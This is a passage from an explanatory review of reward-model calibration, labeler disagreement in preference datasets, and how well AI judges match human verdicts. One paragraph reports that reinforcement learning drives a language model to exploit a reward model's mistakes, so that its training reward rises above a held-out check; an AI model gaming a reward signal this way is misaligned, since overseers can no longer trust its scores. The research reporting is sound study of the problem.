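The Bradley–Terry formula is the special case with a = 1 and b = 0. Fitting a and b on half the pairs in a reward-model benchmark gave an expected calibration error under 3% on the other half. This measure groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the difference between stated probability and observed frequency across the groups. The fitted values apply to one model and one dataset, so another model would need its own.

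Without such a correction, the errors can be large. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 26.7% for a baseline language model, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions of a reward model designed to output probabilities. The researchers grouped scores into bad, normal and good, and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The figures therefore concern how often the model is right about a settled answer, not how well it predicts the way a group of people will divide.

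*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on a benchmark that requires picking the best of four responses, and found that calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with accuracy. The correlation was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for math and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that quality varies gradually in the first two areas, whereas a small error can make a math answer completely wrong. If so, the margin is a better measure of the quality gap between two pieces of advice than between two proofs.

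The scale can differ between prompts even for a single model. *InfAlign* (2024) trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, sampled 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and compared the responses' scores with their ranks. The relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt, which the paper calls miscalibration. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because a model can predict votes well on average even if a one-point lead moves a response up many places on one prompt and few on another.

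### Labels on both sides of the test

The most serious objection to using the margin to measure the quality gap is that it's circular. The reward model learns its margins from labelers' choices, and researchers then test those margins against more choices by similar labelers. If labelers tend to prefer longer responses, for example, the reward model learns that preference, and agreement can match the formula perfectly even if the margin measures only the difference in length.

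What the margin measures also depends on the question the reward model was trained on. Anthropic's researchers found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. Two reward models can therefore give the same pair wide margins in opposite directions, and each margin can be a fair summary of the labels its model was trained on.

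The plot still provides some evidence. The reward model scored the held-out pairs from their text alone, and labels on new pairs might not have become more consistent as the margin widened. If disagreement were random carelessness, equally common on all pairs, accuracy would have leveled off well below 100% however wide the margin. A close match to the formula shows that how much labelers disagree depends on the responses in a way a model can learn. It doesn't show that the responses labelers agree on are better.

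To get around the circularity, researchers need information about the gap that doesn't come from the choices. One candidate is how long a labeler takes to decide, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to learn preference strength. One baseline in the paper uses a fixed formula to calculate the size of the gap from the decision time, and takes the direction from the label. *ResponseRank* notes that assuming such a formula is a strong assumption. Decision times also need adjusting before comparison, because people take longer over long responses and slow readers take longer over everything.

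Another partial check is to compare reward-model scores with many human votes on whole systems. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates a reward model predicted between systems with those implied by the systems' Elo ratings. The reward model overvalued some systems' responses. Adjusting it with Chatbot Arena ratings reduced the mismatch, even for systems not used in the adjustment. The margin between two systems' responses can therefore include a bias toward one system's style that voters don't share.

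### Responses unlike the training data

A reward model's calibration holds only for responses like those it was tested on. One of Anthropic's benchmark questions is about how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the writer admits not knowing, and the worse response is a detailed account that wrongly gives the number of electors as 270. The reward model strongly preferred the inaccurate account. People had written both responses, but the model had trained only on responses from language models.

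Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse, because it trains a language model to write whatever scores highly, including responses that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. Anthropic's researchers split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well with one and used the other as a check. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

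When crowdworkers compared versions of the language model from different points in training, the improvement in Elo points was much smaller than the reward-model scores had predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the crowdworkers' conversations with the models differed from the stored conversations used for scoring.

Adding margins together may also overstate the gap. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, the formula gives A a margin of 4 over C and a 98% chance of winning. The researchers expected the true margin to be less than 4, even if the two smaller margins were accurate. This matters most when comparing a much-improved model with its starting point, where few labelers have compared the responses directly.

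To address this, they kept collecting labels on responses from the latest models and retrained the reward model about once a week. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the language model trained with this mixture to one trained only on comparisons of the starting model's responses.

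## Pairs on which annotators hold strong, opposite views

An evenly split vote can hide strong preferences on both sides. In one pair that divided labelers, a user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was a 356-word list of things to consider, and the other was a 53-word explanation that it depends on the person's taste. The two responses are very different, but some people want the list and others want the short answer.

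Zhang and colleagues, who give this example, searched for such pairs in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labels each. The datasets' creators had published only combined labels, and Zhang's team released the individual ones. MultiPref's labels came from 189 people recruited through Prolific, and HelpSteer2's came from roughly 1,000 US crowdworkers hired through Scale AI. The labelers agreed only modestly, with weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

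### How many pairs diverge

Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if labelers disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The definition is broad enough to include a pair on which three people significantly preferred A and one slightly preferred B.

Split preferences, where labelers significantly preferred opposite responses, are less common. The paper reports them in 11% of MultiPref pairs (misprinted as 0.11%) and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures may be swapped, because the test sets have split preferences in 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%). Split preferences make up a bit less than half of the diverging pairs in the test sets.

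These shares don't show that people have different tastes, because noise alone could produce them. If every pair had 65% agreement, 64% of pairs would have at least one dissenter among four labelers. Strong dissent is less likely to arise by chance, but it wouldn't be rare. If each labeler had a 20% chance of giving a random significant preference, about 10% of pairs would have significant preferences on both sides, and with a 25% chance about 14% would (calculated for this reference). Evidence that tastes differ therefore has to come from the characteristics of the diverging pairs and whether anything about them is predictable.

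### What labelers disagreed about

Zhang's team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three team members then separately labeled the causes in 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
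| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Different readings of an unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
| Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% |

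Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research found that labelers as a group favor longer responses, but individuals can still differ on how much detail they want, as the necklace pair shows. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals matter there and hardly at all in HelpSteer2. With samples this small, any of the larger percentages could be off by 10 points or more.

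Zhang and colleagues conclude from this coding that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from labeling errors, but the coding doesn't fully support that. The last row of the table covers mistakes in the responses, which some labelers missed or cared less about. No row covers labelers who misread a response or clicked the wrong button, and a coder who sees only the finished labels couldn't identify those errors. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a coder can usually find a plausible cause of disagreement, even if it had no effect. The team coded only diverging pairs. Coding a sample of agreed pairs in the same way would have shown whether these differences are more common when people disagree.

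### Margins on diverging pairs

The team then tested whether reward models give smaller margins to diverging pairs. They trained two versions on each dataset, one on a single majority label per pair and the other on every individual label. Both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The table gives the margin as the average probability, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that a model assigned to the response it scored higher.

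| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most labelers called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
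| All test pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

On MultiPref, margins were practically the same for diverging pairs as for agreed ones, and they were widest for pairs with significant preferences on both sides. On HelpSteer2, diverging pairs had slightly narrower margins. In both datasets, margins were clearly narrower on agreed ties, so the models could identify pairs that people found equally good, but they couldn't identify pairs on which people had strong, opposite preferences.

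Training on every label instead of the majority label corrected the model's average overconfidence, but made it no better at identifying the pairs on which annotators strongly disagree. On all MultiPref test pairs, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 76%, but matched individual labels only 66% of the time. The model trained on all labels gave an average probability of 64.7% and matched individual labels 64.8% of the time, so it was calibrated on average, as described in the previous section. Majority labels leave out dissenting votes, so a model trained on them predicts too much agreement.

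To measure this, Zhang and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. The detector rated pairs with smaller margins as more divisive, and the diverging pairs were those with significant disagreement. Across the models trained on single scores, including two larger public reward models, the AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.49. With test sets of this size, the standard error is about 0.04 (calculated for this reference), so most of these values are indistinguishable from guessing. The lowest value, from Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, suggests that its margins were wider on diverging pairs than on agreed ones.

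This result is surprising if all disagreement is noise around a shared sense of quality. Suppose the true quality gaps followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, which gives 70% agreement, and a model's margins equaled the true gaps. A small margin would then distinguish pairs with any dissent among four labelers from unanimous ones with an AUROC of about 0.80 (calculated for this reference). Real margins are much less accurate, so a lower value is unsurprising, but noise doesn't explain values at or below 0.5.

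A likely explanation is that when people feel strongly about a pair, the two responses tend to be very different. The model has learned that people usually like longer or better-formatted responses, so it gives a wide margin to pairs that differ a lot in length. The same difference divides the labelers. A small margin therefore identifies similar responses rather than pairs that divide labelers.

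### Predicting a range of opinions

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response. In one design, the model outputs the mean and variance of that distribution. It represents a labeler's verdict as depending on the difference between a reward drawn for A and one drawn for B. A difference under 0.5 in either direction means a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference, and anything larger a significant one. The team trained the model to match the full set of labels on each pair, including ties and strengths. A pair looks divisive when the two variances are large compared with the difference between the means.

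This model matched individual labels as often as the best single-score model (66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2), and its AUROCs on the two datasets were 0.62 and 0.58, respectively. Another design, usable only on HelpSteer2, predicts how labelers will spread their ratings over the five-point scale and treats a response as divisive if it is likely to get both 1s and 5s. It had the highest AUROC, 0.65, but its accuracy was 2 points lower.

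The improvement is modest. If the detector's scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.65 means that a filter that wrongly flags 10% of agreed pairs would catch only about 23% of the split ones (calculated for this reference). The result is more important as evidence about why people disagree. Nobody could predict a random misclick from the text of two responses, so if a model can partly predict which pairs will divide people, and a small margin can't, something in the responses is causing part of the division. This is better evidence for differing tastes than the list of causes.

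### How an AI judge handled the same pairs

The team also gave the pairs to an AI judge, using the instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and counted how often it named a winner instead of a tie.

| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

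On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner 7 percentage points less often on diverging pairs, but chance could explain the difference, and the rate was back to 65% on the most divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call diverging pairs ties. That depends on what the judge is asked, since a judge asked what most people prefer could reasonably name a winner when the vote is three to one.

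When people were divided over a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge also tended to favor compliance, choosing it 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In a separate test on unclear prompts, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to responses that asked the user to clarify. A developer might reasonably want a model to refuse if any users would want it to, or to ask before guessing, but such a model would lose points on this kind of evaluation.

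Zhang and colleagues tested whether this affects WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to score responses to real users' requests. They ranked its prompts by how divisive their best HelpSteer2 detector rated the responses of five leading models, then read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always scored the complying response higher. Eight prompts were unclear. In six of those, a model asked for clarification, and it lost five times. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks or evaluating them separately.

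### Treating disagreement as error

Many developers remove disagreement from their data instead. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five labelers compare each pair on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other, with no option for a tie. The raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. The team kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three were still more than two points apart. These two steps raised kappa to 0.843. They then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878, a level they describe as strong agreement.

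Some of that increase comes from the filtering rules. The scale runs from −3 to 3 and has no zero, so opposite votes that are at most two points apart must be −1 and 1. When three labels split this way, their average is a third of a point from zero and rounds to zero, so the last step removes the pair. Every pair in the final dataset therefore has three labels pointing the same way, even if the original annotators disagreed. A pair on which three people found A much better and two found B much better stays in and looks unanimous, because the three most similar labels are identical (both results calculated for this reference). A similar rule would explain the near-perfect agreement that Khorasani and colleagues found in HelpSteer3.

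Cleaning like this makes sense if the deleted labels are mostly mistakes. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that many are. They had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles for how a chatbot should behave. Where at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other, the human label still favored the other response on 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in a safety dataset from Peking University.

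GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so these figures aren't error rates for people. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two other models from 2024, went against the same principles on 15.6% and 9.3% of the Anthropic pairs, and presumably not always because they were wrong. Reward models that the researchers trained on the human labels give a more useful comparison. They went against the principles 22 to 23% of the time on Anthropic's data, 6 to 7 points less than the labels themselves. Models learn consistent preferences from labels more easily than mistakes that follow no pattern, so the difference plausibly reflects random error. On the Peking University data the difference was only about 1 point, so the labels there seem to contain less random error, or the models learned more of it.

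### People without a settled opinion

Even a careful labeler can lack a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common and that researchers should check for it before deciding how to combine people's preferences. They draw on survey research since the 1960s that found people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the same person can give nearly unrelated answers to the same question months apart. Other research found that people form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

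Their main evidence is from two datasets in which the same person rated similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which collected ratings of chatbot responses from people in 75 countries, scores for near-duplicate items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). The team examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt and response were identical. They classified 25 as reflecting no real opinion and 14 as reflecting opinions formed on the spot. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

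The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. In 281 cases, a person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of them. In the most extreme case, someone rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 and another as 0. The request rated 0 was phrased as a plan to maximize power output, so the person may have read it as an engineering question.

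The evidence also supports a milder conclusion, because people's scores in PRISM stayed within 15 points in four out of five cases. The 44 cases are examples of inconsistency and don't measure how often people have no opinion. Someone who scores a response 87 one day and 54 another might still prefer it to the alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

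Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the most inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half of the labelers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency is biased in one direction rather than harmless noise. But a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency test will tend to favor strict raters. Filtering could therefore remove a more permissive view as well as unreliable labels. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

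### Several acceptable responses

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue nearly the opposite, that developers average away valid differences. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question is about the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it is about the formation of Malaysia. Keeping only the most popular answer teaches a model that the other is worse.

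Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. At least two of the three people accepted more than one response on 79% of the prompts. They call the additional responses a hidden consensus that picking a single winner would discard.

This number is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each of them had accepted responses at random at that rate, at least two of the three people would have accepted more than one response on about 80% of prompts (calculated for this reference). The participants probably weren't choosing at random, since they wrote reasons for each judgment and some of the examples are convincing. But with only three people per prompt, the figure would be about the same either way.

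The study also measures something slightly different from split preferences, because in 70% of cases the same person accepted more than one response. That is closer to a tie than to a dispute, but a forced choice between two acceptable responses would make it look like disagreement. Chua and colleagues make the better point that a forced choice always produces a winner, even when nobody would object to the other response. We can't tell from the study how often this happens elsewhere, because the researchers picked value-laden prompts and a setting where they expected several valid answers.

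### Asking the same person again

Having the same people judge a pair twice can separate random noise from real differences in taste, and it can also identify people with no settled opinion. The most informative person to ask again is one who preferred B when the other three preferred A.

- If the dissent was random error around a shared standard, the dissenter will usually join the majority. With 65% agreement on every pair, they would choose B again only 23% of the time.
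- If the dissenter has no real opinion, they will choose B about half the time.
- If the dissenter has a stable taste, they will usually choose B again. In the earlier 70/30 example, dissenters would repeat their choice 85% of the time (all calculated for this reference).

A test wouldn't have to be large. If the four labelers of each of 100 split MultiPref pairs judged it again, they would add 400 labels to the roughly 40,000 in the dataset. The overall rate at which people repeated their choices would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, or somewhat more because the same people would judge several pairs. The rate would also give a rough estimate of the share of labelers with stable preferences. On evenly split pairs, if some labelers always repeat their choices and the rest choose at random, a 75% repeat rate means that half of them have stable preferences.

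Repeating a comparison can't separate every kind of disagreement. Somebody who always picks the longer response without reading it will be very consistent. If one labeler takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will also be consistent, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that they differ in how they read the question, not in what they value. Swapping the order of the responses and rewording the instructions would expose some careless habits. To detect different readings of "helpful", researchers would have to ask labelers what they meant by it, or ask about each quality separately, as *Safe RLHF* did.

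## Whether AI judges follow the same pattern

Developers often use a language model instead of a person to judge which of two responses is better. An AI judge could resemble human labelers in some ways but not others. It might match people's choices more often when the quality gap is wide, repeat its own verdicts more reliably on those pairs, and declare ties where people do. For example, a program that always picks the longer response would match people fairly often, because people tend to prefer longer responses, and it would repeat its verdicts perfectly, but it would almost never declare a tie. The evidence on AI judges is strongest for matching people's choices, thinner for repeating verdicts, and mostly unfavorable for ties.

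### Matching people on easy and hard pairs

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports the best-known figures. On comparisons without ties, GPT-4 picked the same answer as a person 85% of the time, while two people picked the same answer 81% of the time. GPT-4 didn't need unusual insight to exceed 81%, because the highest rate at which any judge could match a person's choice is usually above the rate at which two people agree. Here that maximum is between 81% and 89% (calculated for this reference). The 85% may be slightly too high if it includes votes that labelers changed after seeing GPT-4's judgment.

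The researchers also found that GPT-4 matched people about 70% of the time when the two models being compared had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when the win rates were furthest apart. People also agree with each other more when the gap is wider, but part of the rise would occur even if the judge knew only which model wrote each answer. If one model wins 95% of the comparisons that aren't ties, such a judge could match people in 95% of them by always picking that model. If the two models win equally often, always picking the same one would match people half the time.

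The 70% figure is therefore more informative, because knowing which model wrote an answer helps little on those pairs. If no predictor could have done better there, two people would have agreed on 58 to 70% of the pairs (calculated for this reference), close to the rates for hard pairs in the human experiments. In Wang and colleagues' test, which sorted pairs by reward-model margin and so did not rely on the models' win rates, GPT-4 matched human labels barely more often than chance on the closest pairs.

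*Beyond correlation* (2024) argues that a single overall correlation between human and machine labels can hide important differences, and it examines results separately by how uncertain the human labels were. Suppose, in an example calculated for this reference, that people agree on 95% of the clear pairs in a dataset and 55% of the close ones. With equal numbers of each, they agree on 75% overall. An AI judge picks the majority's favorite on every close pair but on only seven of every eight clear pairs. It agrees with a person on 66% of the close pairs and 86% of the clear ones, or 76% overall, so it appears slightly better than a human labeler. Its errors show up only when the clear pairs are examined separately, because there it agrees with people 9 points less often than they agree with each other.

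### Favoring the stronger model

Questions with checkable answers allow a stricter test, because the right response can be known without relying on human opinion. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges two worked solutions to a math problem and asked whether both, neither, or only one was correct, and if only one, which. The researchers used eight open models to write solutions, paired them in every combination, and showed each pair in both orders. The best judge overall was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

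| Pairs of solutions | School word problems | Multiple-choice problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| Both solutions give the same answer | 95% | 80% | 79% |
| The solutions give different answers | 70% | 57% | 49% |
| Exactly one solution is correct | 78% | 66% | 72% |

The judge was least accurate overall on the hardest problems. Stephan and colleagues point out that people don't necessarily follow this pattern, because someone who can't solve a problem may still spot a wrong step in another person's solution.

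They then looked only at pairs with one correct solution, and compared each judge's accuracy with the difference between the two models' own scores on the problem set. This difference accounted for more than 78% of the variation in accuracy (r² above 0.78). Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the correct solution came from a much stronger model, but was often below 20% when it came from the weaker model.

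Each of these pairs has one right solution and one wrong one, so the gap in correctness is always the same, while the gap between the models varies. A judge's accuracy can therefore rise steeply with the gap between two models even if the judge is no more accurate when two responses differ greatly than when they differ slightly. This could partly explain the rise from 70% to nearly 100% on MT-Bench.

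Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges are biased towards stronger models, and suggest that these models write more convincingly. Their evidence is that they could predict 70 to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the writing, such as sequences of parts of speech. But a judge could fail on problems that only the weaker model solves even if style didn't influence its verdict. These problems are unusual, and the stronger model may have made a mistake so natural that the judge would make it too. The weaker model may also have reached the right multiple-choice answer by luck, with poor reasoning.

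With either explanation, a judge can do well on average and still be of little use for choosing between two answers. Suppose the stronger model solves 80% of problems, the weaker one solves 40%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When exactly one of them is right, it is the stronger one 86% of the time. A judge that is 95% accurate when the stronger model is right and 20% accurate when the weaker one is right gets 84% of these pairs correct, slightly worse than always choosing the stronger model's answer (calculated for this reference). Similarly, Stephan and colleagues found that their judges reliably identified which model was better on average, but using them to pick individual answers didn't reliably improve results. It worked better to have the judge solve the problem itself and take the majority answer among its own and the two models'.

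### Judging answers that people rarely dispute

If AI judges behave like people, they should do best where people almost never disagree. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested this with trivia questions in *Judging the Judges*. The judges marked each answer correct or incorrect using a list of accepted answers, without comparing it to a second response.

Three people each marked the same 1,200 of these answers and matched their majority vote 98.5% of the time on average. Each person's own vote counted towards the majority, but two of them would still have agreed on about 97% of answers (calculated for this reference). The best of the 13 judges, Llama 3 70B, was 8 points behind the people on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure similar to Cohen's kappa. Many judges sometimes rejected answers that matched an accepted answer word for word, and uncertainty about what people want can't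 explain those errors.

Percentages alone would have hidden some of the difference. Llama 3 8B, a smaller judge, agreed with people on well over 80% of answers but scored only 59 out of 100 on Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement.

Newer judges seem to have caught up on this kind of task. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three experts score 1,994 answers against a reference answer, giving full, partial or no credit. Pairs of experts agreed with an average kappa of 0.801. Of 54 language models that did the same task, 27 agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, including four that agreed slightly more closely, with kappas of 0.804 to 0.813. The team cautions that such consistency could come from greater reliability or from oversimplifying complex judgments. The two studies used different questions and rules, so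 they don't measure a trend, but the 2025 results are good evidence that AI judges can reach human-level agreement when there is a reference answer to check against.

That is a narrower ability than recognizing which of two good responses people will prefer. Neither study shows what happens as the quality gap between two responses shrinks.

### Repeating a verdict when the order changes

The easiest way to check whether an AI judge is consistent is to swap the order of the two responses and ask again. A judge that prefers the first position may pick A when A comes first and B when B comes first. Stephan and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that this bias can be a sign that the judge is unsure.

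A simple model shows why swapping the order of the responses should matter most on close pairs. Suppose a judge scores two responses, adds a fixed bonus of 0.5 to whichever comes first, and picks the higher total. Its verdict will change with the order only if the original scores differ by less than 0.5. If the differences follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2, this happens on the closest 20% or so of pairs (calculated for this reference). These are the pairs the judge scores as close, which may not be the ones people find close. Our judge that always picks the longer response would never change its verdict with the order.

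*MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) gives a rough indication of how often the order of the replies matters. It compared ways of writing supportive replies to people who had posted about their emotional struggles on Reddit. Three judges, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, each evaluated every pair six times, three times in each order, and could pick either reply or call a tie.

Two of these judges gave the same label to 66 to 76% of pairs when a tie counted as a label, and to 82 to 91% when pairs that either judge labeled a tie were left out. To explain this gap, at least 16 to 20% of the pairs must have been labeled a tie by one or both judges (calculated for this reference). But in each of the main comparisons, at most 0.4% of the judges' verdicts were ties.

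The most likely explanation is that the researchers combined the six verdicts into one label and counted an even split as a tie. A judge that always chose the first reply would split three to three. If the researchers did combine verdicts this way, most of these ties are pairs on which the judge contradicted itself, and each judge did so on perhaps one pair in ten. This is a guess about the procedure, and the figures don't show whether the contradictions were concentrated on the pairs that people found close. Finding out would require sorting pairs by several people's votes and calculating how often the judge's verdict changes in each group.

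A comparison is labeled a tie both when a person finds the two responses about equal and when an AI judge switches its preference after their order is swapped. These results aren't equivalent, because the judge preferred one response each time.

### Whether judges recognize ties

People often call a tie when they are allowed to. MT-Bench labelers did so on about a fifth of comparisons, by the earlier reconstruction, and graduate students chose "no preference" at about the same rate in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025). AI judges seem to call ties much less often. The three judges in the emotional-support study almost never called a tie in a single verdict, and the judge Zhang and colleagues tested often named a winner on pairs that people agreed were ties.

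If people call a tie on 21% of pairs and a judge never does, the judge can't match them on more than 79% of pairs when ties count. Dropping the ties removes this limit, but it can also make judges that pick a winner at different rates look alike. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports that GPT-4 and other judges matched people about equally often on non-tied Chatbot Arena votes, but that GPT-4 cast many more of those votes.

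The measured agreement between people and an AI judge can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (September 2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built an assistant that decides whether to ask a clarifying question before it answers. GPT-4o mini scored the final answers by comparing each one with a reference answer. To check the scores, eight people each judged 12 pairs of answers, and they marked 39 of the 96 pairs as equally good. In the other 57, the answer they preferred had the higher automatic score 41 times. That is 72% agreement if ties are left out and 43% if they count as disagreements.

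| How the 39 ties count | Agreement between people and the automatic scores |
|---|---|
| Left out | 72% |
| As if people had tossed a coin | 63% |
| As disagreements | 43% |

The researchers report the 72%, with a margin of error from 59% to 82%. The other two figures were calculated for this reference. The 63% is the best figure to compare with datasets that force a choice, and it falls near the low end of the usual range for agreement between two people. The 43% is unfair to the scoring model, which scored each answer separately and could not call a tie.

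For the same reason, the study can't show whether the automatic scores can be used to identify ties. The researchers could check whether the two scores were closer together on the 39 pairs that people marked equal than on the other 57. If so, they could treat small differences in score as ties. Otherwise, the scores would imply a winner in the two fifths of pairs where people saw none.

In the math study, judges could answer that both solutions were correct, which is a kind of tie. The four best judges were right more than 95% of the time when this was the true answer. They were right far less often when both solutions were wrong, which was their weakest case. Their high accuracy when both solutions were correct doesn't prove that they recognized correct reasoning, because a judge that always answered "both correct" would score 100% on those pairs. Thakur and colleagues found that judges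 of trivia answers tended to be lenient, which would produce the same pattern.

### Whether people and models find the same pairs difficult

An AI judge that never calls a tie might still find the same pairs hard as people do. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this on 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, each judged by two students from a group of 33. They took a model's preference to be the response with the lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. They labeled the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences in perplexity as having no preference.

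How much two models disagreed on a pair was almost unrelated to how much two students disagreed on it, with a correlation of about 0.1. But two labels give little information about how divisive a pair is. When the same students rated each response separately instead of comparing them, their disagreements on the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.2. Even a model that identified exactly which pairs were close would probably not have had a high correlation with the students' disagreements.

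The researchers also asked models directly how hard each item was to judge, and found no relation between the models' answers and the students' disagreements. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest date from 2024. Larger models might do better, since agreement with the students' choices rose with model size when the researchers used perplexity, though it didn't rise steadily when they asked the models for a verdict.

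### Why judges agreeing with each other isn't enough

Comparing AI judges with one another is cheaper than comparing them with people, so researchers sometimes treat agreement between judges as evidence that their verdicts are reliable. Han and colleagues' emotional-support study measured how often AI judges agreed with one another and with human experts. Five experts with graduate training in psychology scored and ranked the replies. The researchers converted these scores and rankings into choices in two ways, so the last three rows show ranges.

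| Who is compared | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air | 71% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air | 76% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini and experts | 57–64% | 66–74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and experts | 49–60% | 58–70% |
| GLM-4.5-Air and experts | 63–69% | 69–77% |

Every AI judge agreed more with the other AI judges than with the experts. Han and colleagues see the high agreement between judges as a sign of reliability, partly because it exceeds the 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench. That comparison isn't very informative, because MT-Bench used different questions and different people.

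The judges' 82 to 91% agreement with one another is also less impressive than it looks, because each judge picked the reply from the researchers' own system in 77 to 79% of comparisons. Two judges picking it that often at random would agree about two thirds of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives kappas of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 (calculated for this reference).

A more basic problem is that high agreement between two judges doesn't show that either is good. Good judges should agree often, since two judges that each match the same person on 90% of pairs must agree with each other on at least 80%, because each departs from that person on only 10%. But if two judges agree with each other on 90% of pairs, we know only that their rates of matching that person differ by at most 10 points. Both rates could be 95%, or both could be 50%.

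The judges could also agree because they have learned the same habits. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, labels from two models usually had a weighted kappa above 0.8, compared with 0.40 between two students. Instruction-tuned models agreed more with their own pre-tuning versions than with the students, even though the researchers think the tuning almost certainly included the same dataset.

### Verifiable and subjective criteria

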